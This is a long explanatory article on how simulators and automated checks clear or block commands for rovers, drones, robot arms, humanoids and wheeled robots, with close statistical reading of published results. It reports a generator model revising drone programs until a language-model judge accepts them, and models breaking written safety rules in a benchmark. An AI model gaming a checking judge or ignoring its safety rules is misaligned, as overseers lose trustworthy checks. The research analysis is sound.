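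A limit also has to be loose enough to let the rover finish its work. When the rover stopped on sol 548, one front wheel was already at the crest of the ripple, so the planners tried again on sol 551 and allowed 90 per cent slip in any single measurement. The rover stopped again because its average slip over 1.5 m had reached 78 per cent, which exceeded a separate limit. The planners then reset all the slip limits for difficult sand, and on sol 555 the rover crossed the ripple with a peak slip of 78 per cent and drove 237 m in total. The original limit had blocked a crossing that the rover could survive, but the planners learned this by accepting more risk on ground similar to the kind that trapped Spirit.

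The rover can use its cameras to choose a route as well as to stop. JPL's Steven Lee, quoted in Geo.tv's *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026), says that 90 per cent of its drives are autonomous. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map from stereo images and selects the safest path towards the next goal, so the rover can avoid a boulder that was missing from the simulation.

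Sand is harder for AutoNav, because the software assesses only the shape of the terrain. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, note that human planners still have to mark possible sand traps as areas to avoid. Beyond the range of the rover's latest images, they use orbital maps in which one pixel typically covers 30 to 60 cm. Avoiding the marked areas also depends on locating the rover on that map. During the 2022 campaign the rover could not do this autonomously, so its position became less certain the further it drove. On sol 385, after about 470 m under a single plan, it reached a corridor between two craters, both of which the planners had marked as forbidden. Its position was by then so uncertain that no path was guaranteed to avoid both craters, and it stopped, as the planners had expected.

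### Two drives and 169 drives

The two successful drives in December are very weak evidence of how often the simulation clears a bad plan. Even if each cleared drive had a 78 per cent chance of going wrong, both would succeed about one time in twenty.

Perseverance's earlier record is more useful. JPL planned 169 drives in the rover's first 562 sols, of which 148 finished successfully, 15 ended in an unexpected fault, and 6 never started, for reasons unrelated to driving. About 9 per cent of the drives that started ended in a fault. At that rate, two drives in a row would both succeed 82 per cent of the time. A planner with twice the fault rate would still complete both two times out of three.

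The 9 per cent is not a false clearance rate either, because the rover stopped before the faults caused serious harm and some stops may have been unnecessary. The causes of the faults show where the predictions were weak. Verma and colleagues attribute three of the 15 faults to excessive slip, all on sand. A fourth occurred when a motor command timed out during a high-slip turn on sand. In a fifth, visual odometry failed because the sand had too few features to track. Four more came from the limits on tilt, suspension and heading. Five involved the software's internal state, including several from a known bug that had a small chance of appearing in any drive. In the last, AutoNav found no safe path.

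Sand thus caused at least a third of the faults, and it can also make them harder for the rover to detect. The rover measures slip by tracking visible features from one image to the next, and smooth sand has few. On such ground, a wrong slip forecast is more likely to occur together with a poor slip measurement.

### Ingenuity's cameras

A rover can stop and wait when its measurements are unreliable, but the Ingenuity helicopter, which arrived with Perseverance, had to keep flying on whatever motion estimate it had until it reached the ground.

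NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how the helicopter made that estimate. Motion sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and the software added up these measurements to calculate position, speed and orientation. Small errors would soon have accumulated, so a camera facing the ground took 30 pictures a second to correct them. The software read each picture's timestamp and predicted where known surface features should appear then. It used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate.

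On Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, one image went missing about 54 seconds after take-off. Losing one image would have mattered little, but every later image then carried the wrong time. The software therefore compared each image with a prediction for a different moment and corrected errors that did not exist. At the planned speed of 4 m per second, the helicopter moved 13 cm between images, so a timing error of even one image could produce a noticeable mismatch. The helicopter began to sway back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

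Ingenuity landed safely within about 5 m of its target. NASA credits two design decisions. Engineers had given the flight controller a large *stability margin*, meaning that it could tolerate substantial errors, including timing errors, before losing control. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore its camera during the last part of the descent, so the false corrections stopped before touchdown. Neither measure required engineers to predict this particular fault. By the time of Verma and colleagues' 2023 paper, Ingenuity had flown 32 times, and a JPL engineer was still leading a project to simulate the helicopter efficiently enough for use in operations.

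On its last flight, in January 2024, the Ingenuity helicopter flew over sand with few features for its camera to track and damaged its rotor blades on landing. When Perseverance's visual odometry failed on featureless sand, the only consequence was that the rover did not finish that drive.

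## Drone missions and robot-arm motions run first in a simulator

JPL's engineers read the results of a rover simulation before they send the commands. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) uses a language model to read the simulation results instead. The system checks drone programs that a language model has written from a plain-English request, for example to deliver parcels or survey a field.

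Checks on the program come before any simulated flight. A parser finds syntax errors in the Python code, and a lookup catches calls to functions the drone doesn't have. A language model then compares the program with the request, for instance to see whether a delivery program includes the return to the depot.

A program that passes these checks runs in a physics simulator, Gazebo or AirSim, which records the flight. For simple navigation tasks with one correct path, ordinary code compares each recorded waypoint with the correct one and allows an error of 2 m. Farm surveys and similar missions have many acceptable paths, so a language model judges the recording. It receives a list of numbers giving the drone's positions, headings and hovering times, and a text description of the buildings and no-fly areas. It has no geometry software, so it must work out from the text whether the path ran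 through a building.

If a program fails, AeroEval sends the model that wrote it a diagnosis, and the rewritten program starts again at the first check. After 15 failed attempts, the system refers the mission to a person.

The simulated flight catches errors that are hard to see in the code. When Astu and colleagues switched off the trajectory judge, delivery programs that had passed the program checks flew into a building in eight of ten runs, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field.

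### What the success rate measures

The main experiment ran five kinds of mission ten times each. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in 2025, both wrote the programs and judged the flights.

| Mission | Successful runs, one attempt | Successful runs, full pipeline | Programs the trajectory judge rejected | Programs it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 27 | 9 |
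| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 64 | 6 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 of 50 (34%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 103 | 48 |

(The paper also gives 44 as the number of accepted programs, one for each successful run.)

A run counts as successful if AeroEval's own checks accept one of its programs. The rise from 34 to 88 per cent therefore shows that the generator can satisfy the checks when it is given feedback on its errors and up to 15 attempts. It doesn't show how many of the accepted missions would fly correctly, which depends on how often the checks accept a bad program.

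### Misreading a correct simulation

To test the trajectory judge, Astu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on 15 recorded flights. The experts rejected 12 flights, and the judge accepted 3 of them. It also accepted all 3 flights that the experts approved. With so few cases, the exact 95 per cent interval for the share of flights experts would reject but the judge accepts runs from about 5 to 57 per cent.

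These errors occurred because the judge misread the simulator's record of where the drone went. They are not part of the sim-to-real gap, and even a simulator with perfect physics and terrain would not prevent this kind of false clearance.

Running the judge again would not help much either. It gave the same verdict all three times on 14 of the 15 flights, so at least two of its three wrong acceptances would probably recur. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same verdict as the judge on 87 per cent of the flights, but both models could be wrong about the same flight.

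The counts in the table show that the judge's error rate must vary between missions. If it accepted a quarter of all bad farm surveys, the 27 it rejected would be the other three quarters, and all 9 it accepted would be bad. For radio towers, if all 64 rejections were correct, the judge accepted at most 6 of 70 bad programs, or about 9 per cent. A single false-acceptance rate from 12 flights is therefore a poor guide to any particular mission.

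Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the judge accepts each bad program with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n bad programs gets through is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If q is 25 per cent, the chance of falsely clearing at least one of five bad programs is 76 per cent. If q is 9 per cent, the chance is still 38 per cent. This is a mild form of the search problem that Wan and colleagues describe, because the generator revises its program until the judge accepts it. Astu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator and the judge may also share misunderstandings, since o3-mini does both jobs.

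Software can do much of this reading more reliably. Given the path and the outline of a building as numbers, a few lines of geometry can compute the smallest distance between them. For rules about the order of events, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They apply it to simulated household robots. The rule that a stove must not stay on forever becomes

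$$G(\text{StoveOn} \rightarrow F\,\neg\text{StoveOn})$$

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever the stove is on, it is off at some later moment. A program can test this on a recorded run without interpreting prose. SENTINEL combines several simulated runs into a tree of possible outcomes and tests the rules on every branch. The result covers only the sampled branches, and Zhan and colleagues state that it is not a formal guarantee.

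Safety rules still have to be written as formulas. When Zhan and colleagues asked language models to translate rules from English, GPT-5.5 produced a formula with the intended meaning for 71 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.7 for 76 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 85 per cent. A mistranslated rule can therefore cause a false clearance even if software applies the formula correctly. SENTINEL's own safety tests avoid this problem by using formulas that the researchers prepared.

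In the household tests, a plan can be run in simulation as well as read. GPT-5.5's written plans satisfied the safety rules in 90 per cent of cases, but only 67 per cent of its simulated runs were safe. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Some hazards, such as a robot putting a phone down where it could get wet, appeared only when the simulator calculated where the objects ended up.

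### Three flights in an open field

Astu and colleagues also flew three of the accepted programs on a DJI Ryze Tello, a small consumer drone. They made one flight each for delivery, farm survey and search-and-track, and all three succeeded. In the search-and-track flight, the drone found and followed a person in a high-visibility vest.

Three successes are weak evidence, for the same reason as Perseverance's two drives. If the flights are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, p could be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence:

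$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 consecutive flights without a failure. A sample of that size could also be used to correct the simulated success rate statistically.

Even the limit of 63 per cent holds only if the flights are comparable with one another and with the missions a user would fly. The flights were three different missions, scaled down because of the Tello's short battery life. A domain expert reviewed each program before take-off, so the flights tested the pipeline and the expert together. They also took place in an open field about 50 m in radius, with no buildings for a delivery drone to hit, so the most common delivery error in the simulator could not have caused a crash there.

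Rejected programs never flew, so the flights give no information about false blocks.

### A clip missing from the digital twin

AeroEval's simulator has finished its work by the time the drone takes off. A robot arm from NVIDIA and the University of California, San Diego, instead uses its simulator throughout the task. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SILO*, trained the arm to pull cables through U-shaped clips, which they call harnesses. During the task, the arm's software repeats this cycle:

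1. It reads the real arm's joint angles and copies them into a digital twin.
2. It estimates the position of the cable near the gripper from a stereo camera.
3. A trained neural network chooses a movement.
4. The simulated arm carries out the movement in the digital twin.
5. The real arm moves to the joint angles that the simulated arm reached.

The digital twin works more like a safety filter than a check that clears or blocks each command. If the network outputs a movement that would push the gripper into a clip, the simulated arm stops at the clip's surface, and the real arm receives a target outside the clip.

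SILO also deals with a mismatch between the simulated and real motor controllers. Tao and colleagues tried the usual remedy of tuning the simulated controller to move like the real one, but an average error of half a degree per joint remained. At a clip 0.7 m from the robot's base, half a degree at the base joint moves the gripper sideways by about 6 mm, and the rope they used is 7.9 mm thick. In SILO, the real arm only has to reach the simulated joint angles, and the next cycle starts from the arm's actual position, so the errors don't accumulate.

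In tests with a single clip, SILO succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The tuned controller succeeded in none, but this rose to 10 of 20 when its training penalised contact with the clip and the table. Collisions thus account for much of the difference. The gap between 15 and 10 could be chance, since each method had only 20 trials.

Tao and colleagues also ran the same network with the clip left out of the digital twin. The simulated arm moved freely through the empty space, and the real arm followed it and struck the clip. Their evidence is a pair of overlaid videos, which show the failure but not how often it occurs. The collision happened because the clip was missing from the digital twin, not because of an error in the simulated physics or in the way the software used the result.

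The digital twin would also omit a person's hand or a forgotten screwdriver. If somebody had moved a clip by a few centimetres, the twin would still show it in its old position, because SILO takes the shapes and positions of the clips as given. The Franka arm stops when it meets too much force, a safeguard that needs no model but acts only after contact.

The digital twin also lacks the cable. Tao and colleagues simulated one for training but left it out at run time, when the camera supplies its position. The network can respond to the cable, but the simulator cannot predict that the cable will snag on a clip. With SILO and the best network, snagging was the only kind of failure they observed. The arm routed the rope through one clip in all 24 trials, two in 22 of 24 and three in 18 of 24.

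### Several arms in one workspace

Two arms that share a table can each follow a safe path and still collide. *CoEnv* (2026) describes a system for two or three arms in which a coding agent, Claude Code, writes a single program for all the arms. The agent runs the program in a digital twin, studies what went wrong and rewrites it, up to ten times.

The system builds the twin using two or three cameras that measure colour and depth. Beforehand, the team generates a 3D model of each object from a few reference photographs, scales it to its real size, and assigns it a mass and a friction value typical of its category. When a task begins, one neural network finds each object's outline in the camera images, and a language model tells similar objects apart. Another network estimates each object's position and orientation from each camera that sees it, and the software averages the estimates. The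 software also adjusts the assumed camera positions by rendering the simulated scene and comparing it with the real images until the error settles at about a millimetre.

Averaging reduces errors that differ between cameras, but not errors they share. If one of two cameras places a cube 6 mm too far left and the other is correct, the average is 3 mm off. The twin covers only rigid objects for which a model exists, so it may lack an unexpected object on the table, just as SILO's lacked the clip.

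Before the real arms move, the software checks for collisions between them. It takes each arm's joint angles q at the start and end of a movement and fills in the steps between them:

$$\tilde{q}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{start} + \alpha\,q_{end}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It uses these angles and the shapes of the arm's links to compute the *swept volume*, which is all the space the arm passes through during the movement. It clears the movement only if no two arms' swept volumes overlap. Otherwise it discards the movement and plans again. Checking the whole path matters because two arms can be well apart at the start and end of a movement but collide halfway.

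The rule can be too strict. Two arms that pass through the same spot a second apart never touch, but the check blocks them because their swept volumes overlap. The check also misses collisions with the table, the objects on it and anybody standing nearby, because it compares the arms only with each other. The rule as stated has no safety margin either. If the simulated arms clear each other by 5 mm and each real arm is 3 mm out of place towards the other, the real arms touch.

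No two arms collided in 100 real trials. The same calculation as for the drone, again assuming comparable trials, puts the collision rate below about 3 per cent. It is harder to determine how much the check contributed, because programs that had already worked in the twin may rarely have brought the arms close together.

The same digital twin was much less reliable at predicting whether a task would succeed. Programs that the coding agent had developed in it completed the task in 35 of 50 real trials. A common cause of failure was an offset of a few millimetres between the simulated and real positions. A stacked cube slid off the one below, and cucumbers hit the rim of a pot instead of dropping in. When two arms had to lift a ball together, offsets of 2 to 3 mm per arm were enough to spoil the grip. Such errors can make a grasp fail, but they rarely matter for keeping two arms apart if the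 gap between them is several centimetres. The real arms also replay the planned motion without rechecking where the objects are, so they can't correct an offset as they approach.

Simulated images transferred worst, although this evidence comes from training and not from a command check. The *CoEnv* team recorded 200 runs of the same verified program on the real robot and 200 in the digital twin, and used the recordings to train a neural network that controls the arms from camera images. After training on the real recordings, the network stacked cubes in 10 of 10 trials and swept a box with a brush in 7 of 10. After training on the simulated recordings and 20 human demonstrations, it succeeded in 3 stacking trials and no sweeping trials, compared with 4 and 2 after training on the human demonstrations alone. The program had transferred reasonably well because it used the positions of objects,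 but the network had learned from rendered textures and lighting that differed from those in the real camera images. A command check that reads rendered images would be affected by the same difference.

### A laboratory protocol with a missing step

Simulators omit some things because engineers chose not to model them. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory use language models to write protocols for a robotic biology laboratory. A robot arm carries plates of samples between machines that fill, seal, heat, unseal and measure them. Every protocol must run without errors in a digital twin before the real machines execute it.

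The laboratory's ordinary control software also runs the simulated machines, much as Perseverance's planners run the rover's flight software on Earth. When the twin reports an unexpected collision, a movement beyond a robot's reach or an attempt to pick up a plate that isn't there, the control software stops the protocol and the language model receives a description of the error in English.

Hsu and colleagues asked six language models, all from 2025, to write a protocol for PCR, a method of copying DNA. Five of the protocols did not open the heating machine and the plate reader before the arm inserted a plate. In the real laboratory, the arm would have pushed the plate against a closed lid. The digital twin caught the mistake, and with its error messages, all five models produced a protocol that passed within three attempts.

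The simulation found errors that a model missed when it reviewed its own work. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder protocol with two plates and asked it to look for mistakes without using the twin. The model corrected an error that would have put both plates in the same place. It then declared the protocol ready, although the arm would still have tried to put plates into closed machines.

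But one protocol that passed every simulated check would have ruined the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the plate reader measures it. The omission caused no collision in the twin because the arm can carry a sealed plate as easily as an open one, and the twin does not simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology. A researcher noticed the omission, and the model added the step when told about it.

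A simple rule, such as never running the plate reader on a sealed plate, could have caught this error, while better collision physics would not have. But somebody would have had to think of the rule, so Hsu and colleagues keep a human review after the simulation. They ran one PCR protocol on the real machines, where the test samples produced a strong signal and the control samples did not. As with the drone flights, one success shows that the approach can work but is little evidence of how often it fails.

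### A simulated world that waits

A language model may take several seconds to choose an action. Many simulators advance only when they receive an action, so the simulated world does not change during those seconds. In *CoEnv*'s digital twin, for example, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the delay has no effect.

Suppose a robot must pick a box off a conveyor belt that moves at 0.1 m per second, and the model takes five seconds to choose a command. In a paused simulator, the box stays in place during those five seconds, and the grasp succeeds. On the real belt, the box has moved half a metre. The simulator may predict the arm's motion exactly, but the check has approved a command based on the box's old position. The delay can do far more harm if the machine itself keeps moving until it receives a new command, because the distance it travels in that time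 adds to its stopping distance.

One way to avoid the problem is to finish deliberating before the machine moves. The drone programs in AeroEval are complete before take-off, and *CoEnv*'s arms replay a finished motion. There is still a delay between the check and the execution. AeroEval took from about two minutes to 2.4 hours to produce an accepted program, including the simulated flights, and a crane or a parked lorry might move in that time.

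SILO also makes the real robot wait. Routing a cable through three clips took 87 seconds on average, and the arm moved for less than half of that time. The software spent most of the remaining time processing camera images and running the simulator. Waiting works because a cable in a gripper stays roughly where it is while the arm is still. Tao and colleagues state this condition and exclude tasks such as throwing, in which objects keep moving between commands.

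A simulator could reproduce the delay by advancing its world by the time the model took to choose an action, then applying that action. PRISM's digital twin already runs in real time, and the control software sends it commands as it would to the physical machines. Zhan and colleagues left rules with deadlines out of SENTINEL because time does not pass accurately enough in the household simulators they used to test such rules. SENTINEL can test whether a robot eventually turns off the stove, but not whether it does so within ten minutes.

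## A humanoid robot that predicts whether it can still stop safely

A robot arm can wait safely because it stays in place when it stops. A walking humanoid falls over if its motors lose power, so its emergency stop has to be another movement, in which a controller balances the robot and brings it to a stable stand. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *fail-passive gap*, because safety standards for machinery assume that switching a machine off makes it safe.

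Whether the stop works depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate, at each moment, whether a stop triggered now would succeed. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches its standing pose without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit. For a state x, the network estimates the probability

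$$V(x) = \Pr\left(\exists\, T \le T_{max}:\ x_T \in X_{stand},\ x_t \in X_{safe}\ \text{for all}\ t \le T \mid x_0 = x\right)$$

X_stand contains the acceptable standing poses, X_safe contains the states without a fall or other violation, and T_max is the time allowed. A state x counts as stoppable if V(x) reaches a chosen threshold. V describes only one stopping controller, and a better controller might succeed from states where this one fails.

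The monitor could warn an operator that a stop is likely to fail, or trigger the stop early, while it is still likely to work. Triggering it early requires enough warning. If the estimated chance of a successful stop drops from 95 to 20 per cent between two readings, the monitor would trigger the stop when it is already likely to fail. Sun and colleagues leave the connection between the monitor and the robot's controls to future work.

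### Learning from simulated stops

The robot almost never executes the stop, so its logs contain few outcomes to learn from. Sun and colleagues obtained the outcomes from a simulator instead. Their robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, which picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. For the real-robot experiment, they proceeded as follows:

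1. They recorded 40 runs of the task on the real robot. An augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual surroundings on the scene, so software could check for collisions without the robot hitting real objects.
2. They placed a simulated robot in states taken from the recordings and ran the stopping controller from each one.
3. They labelled a state safe if the simulated robot reached its standing pose, and unsafe if it fell or collided.
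4. They trained the network to predict the label from the state.

Sun and colleagues simulated only one stop from each state, and argue that a network trained on enough of the resulting yes-or-no labels learns the probability V. But their training method gives safe and unsafe examples different weights, which shifts the network's output. If unsafe examples counted three times as much, for example, a perfectly trained network would score a state with a 90 per cent chance of a successful stop at 0.75. The score ranks states by risk, but the team still has to choose the threshold by experiment.

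Most unsafe labels came from collisions rather than falls. Typically, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop, because the stopping controller has no information about the surroundings. The results are therefore better evidence about stopping beside a conveyor than about stopping mid-stride.

To save simulation time, the team concentrated on states that the network misjudged. It trained a first network on three runs of the task and measured the network's errors on a separate validation set. It then added three new runs at a time, sampling them densely where errors were largest and sparsely elsewhere, and retrained the network after each round. (The team calls this method PRISM, but it is unrelated to the laboratory system of that name.)

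In simulation, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised rose from 70.0 per cent at the start to 87.9 per cent after 17 rounds, with 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs. Evenly spaced sampling of 54 runs reached 89.2 per cent but needed 12,564 labels. With 7,212 evenly spaced labels from only 30 runs, the network recognised 78.3 per cent. The 17-round result may be higher than this partly because its labels came from more varied runs.

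The threshold determines how many dangers the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises. In the published results, a lower threshold makes the monitor more cautious, so the threshold appears to apply to a danger score and not to V itself. These figures come from a simulated test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged as unsafe |
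|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| 0.49 | 1.6% | 21.4% |
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.53 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.55 | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would flag a stop as unsafe in more than a third of safe states. If it also triggered stops, it would halt the robot unnecessarily in those states.

### Real starting states and simulated physics

Sun and colleagues identify two ways in which simulated stops can differ from real ones. The simulated robot may begin in states that the real robot never reaches, and it may move differently once the stop begins. Starting the simulations from recorded states addresses the first problem, at least for this task. For the second, the team used *domain randomisation*, randomly varying physical properties such as friction and motor strength between simulations so that the network does not depend on one set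 of values.

In tests with altered physics, changes in floor friction increased the network's errors most. The network missed 11.2 per cent of unsafe states under the default settings and at most 12.0 per cent when joint damping or motor gains changed. It missed 13.5 per cent with lower friction and 25.3 per cent with higher friction. Feet that grip the floor can't slip a little to absorb the robot's momentum, so a hard stop can tip the robot over its toes. Recorded joint positions don't measure how well the floor grips, so starting from real states does not remove this error.

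The team held back five recorded runs for the real-robot test. The refined network, trained on 4,099 labels from 33 runs, recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states in the test runs but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. A network trained on 6,820 evenly spaced labels from the same number of runs recognised 93.3 per cent of the unsafe states and 77.3 per cent of the safe ones. With only five test runs, the 0.8-percentage-point difference in detecting unsafe states could easily be chance. The paper gives no real-robot result from before refinement, so it does not show how much refinement helped on this data.

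The labels for these five runs also appear to come from simulated stops. If so, the test shows that the network can reproduce the simulator's results for real starting states, but not that the real robot would have stopped or fallen as the simulator predicted.

### Stopping the physical robot

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, ran the stops on a physical G1. They chose five movements of increasing predicted difficulty and attempted 30 stops during each, triggered near the riskiest moment. In the hardest movement, 28 of the 30 real stops and all of the simulated stops failed. The three easiest movements produced 5 failures in 90 real stops, which the paper describes as a hardware "noise floor" of 3 to 10 percentage points. It attributes these failures to errors in state estimation, mismatched ground contact and delays. For the fourth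 movement, the paper reports both 1 failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50 per cent, so that result is unusable.

The simulator thus identified the most dangerous movement but underestimated the risk of easy ones. This matters because most of the states a monitor clears are easy. However, the evidence is not fully independent of the predictor, because the team did not record the robot's pose and inferred the failures from the predictor's own output.

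*Standing Tall* (2025) reports closer agreement between simulation and hardware for a program that predicts falls in two-legged robots, and concludes that its simulated results can predict hardware outcomes. The program predicts falls from faults that have already occurred, but a stop monitor must predict the result of a movement before it begins.

Long and colleagues' system uses two networks, one estimating the chance of a successful stop and the other how close the robot is to falling. It clears a stop only if both estimates indicate that it is safe for five checks in a row. These checks span a tenth of a second but cause no delay because the networks run continuously. In simulation, the system wrongly cleared 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9 per cent) and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of those that would have worked.

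Blocking the stop protects the robot only if what it does instead is safer. Here it switched its motors to damping, which resists motion but does not keep the robot upright. In separate simulated runs, the robot suffered catastrophic damage in 1.69 per cent of cases with the complete system and in 1.42 per cent when it always attempted the stop. Better predictions will prevent little damage until the robot also has a less damaging way to fall.

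### What a safety level requires

Sun and colleagues claim that detecting more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. A *safety integrity level* (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and the levels range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. According to a glossary by the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 2 allows a failure probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent per use if the function is needed at most once a year. If it is needed more often, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours.

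The 99 per cent figure matches only the first of these limits, and a factory robot would need its monitor far more than once a year. If the robot depended on the monitor once an hour to recognise an unsafe state, missing 0.6 per cent of those states would cause about 0.006 dangerous failures per hour, roughly 6,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

Even the weaker claim needs a much larger test. By the calculation used for the drone flights, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe states would take 299 independent trials without a miss. Successive moments in one run don't count as independent trials because the robot's state barely changes between them. Each trial must also start from a state in which the real stop would fail, so confirming the results physically would mean 299 falls or collisions. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.6 per cent would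 have only about a one in six chance of passing. Showing with the same confidence that the hourly limit is met would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or some 340 years for one robot running continuously.

A safety level also depends on more than test results. ABB's *SIL Methodology* states that the architecture of the system and the quality of its development count too. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the stoppability monitor, list the evidence that a humanoid's stop still lacks:

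- the probability of a dangerous failure per hour
- the share of dangerous faults that the system detects itself
- protection against one cause disabling several safeguards at once
- a safety-rated computer, which the G1 doesn't have

They describe the monitor's output as "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee".

Ding and colleagues also interrupted the communication link to a moving G1 robot 12 times, using four methods, and the robot came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds each time. With only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The test did not involve the learned monitor.

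### A shield that reads real lidar

A slower, wheeled robot can use a simpler check, because it can stop without balancing. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, which divides the robot's software into a large model and a small safety network. The large model interprets the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to the safety network, which combines them with 11 lidar distances and chooses to turn left, turn right or drive forward.

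The safety network is small enough for a verification program to analyse before deployment. The program searches for input regions in which the network obeys rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm. In these regions, the rules must hold whatever the large model outputs, so its mistakes cannot make the network break them. Outside the certified regions, a safety filter called a *shield* replaces any action that breaks the rules. On the real robot, 77.1 per cent of the input space was certified, with 97.6 per cent confidence that violations made up no more than 0.5 per cent of it.

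Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on a Hello Robot Stretch 2 in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m. With the shield, the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes and reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of them. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes, which is 5 of 18 if the team ran the same number. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the unshielded episodes would be only about 2 per cent, so the shield probably helped. But with no collisions in only 18 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 15.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, if the episodes are independent and comparable.

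FEARL's shield checks real distance readings against a rule and does not predict future ones, so errors in a simulator's sensor model cannot directly affect its decision. The decision still depends on the real sensor, and Corsi and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes properly calibrated safety sensors. Their software treats a missing lidar return as 3 m of free space, so the shield could follow its verified rules exactly and still approve a movement towards a surface that reflects the beam away from the sensor.

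The rules can miss obstacles even with perfect readings. As written, the rule for obstacles straight ahead applies only when all three central lidar distances are 20 cm or less. A chair leg that blocks only the middle beam would not trigger it.

### From scripted readings to one physical test

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) designed a benchmark that could measure how safety decisions change as sensor data become more realistic. It tests whether language models that control a humanoid obey five written rules, such as limiting speed to 30 per cent when a person is within 1 m. The first stage gives the model scripted sensor readings as text, the second connects it to a simulated G1 humanoid, and the third uses a real G1 with real sensors.

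The team completed 40 scripted sessions of 100 commands each and repeated the scenario in simulation as a preliminary test. With their full conversation history available, the four models committed these numbers of violations in 500 commands:

| Model | Scripted readings | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 34 |
| qwen3:8b | 156 | 180 |

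The broad ranking stayed the same in simulation, although GPT-4o-mini's violation count varied from 0 to 13 between identical scripted sessions. Sensor error explained only 3 of the 61 violations that the three cloud models (all but qwen3:8b) committed across all scripted sessions, including those with a shortened history. In those 3, the noisy distance reading complied with the rule but the true distance did not. The benchmark added errors of only ±0.1 m, and a real depth camera may fail in other ways.

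In the only physical safety trial reported, the camera on a real G1 was disconnected once, and the robot then withheld movement. The robot ran qwen3:30b, which the team had not tested with scripted readings and which had refused 62 per cent of commands in simulation. Bajrami and colleagues say the systematic physical tests are ongoing.

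## Simulated cameras, lidar and radar in self-driving: which differences change the outcome

The scripted sensor readings in Bajrami and colleagues' benchmark were short texts. Self-driving software needs several camera images, tens of thousands of lidar points and often radar echoes, many times a second. Companies have large recordings of such data from real drives, but these contain only what the sensors read along the path each car took.

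Suppose a car stayed in its lane behind a lorry, and engineers want to know whether overtaking would have been safe. Partway into the manoeuvre, the cameras would have been 2 m further left and recorded road that the lorry had hidden, and the lidar would have picked up the lorry's side. The car's recording contains none of this, so a simulator has to generate it, and then the next set of readings from wherever the software steers. Engineers do most of this work before they release new software, not while a car is driving. But a command check has the same problem, because it also needs the sensor readings that would follow an action nobody has taken.

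### Rendering the view from a path nobody drove

Conventional driving simulators build streets from 3D models made by artists. Reconstruction methods build the scene from the recording itself. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for every point in a scene. To compute one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

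$$C = \sum_i T_i\left(1-e^{-\rho_i\delta_i}\right)c_i, \qquad T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i}\rho_j\delta_j}$$

Here c_i is the colour of sample i, ρ_i is its density, and δ_i is the distance to the next sample. T_i is the share of light that gets past the earlier samples, so a solid object hides whatever is behind it. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded photographs. Engineers can then compute the pixels for a new virtual camera position. Gaussian splatting, a related method, uses a cloud of small translucent blobs in place of the network.

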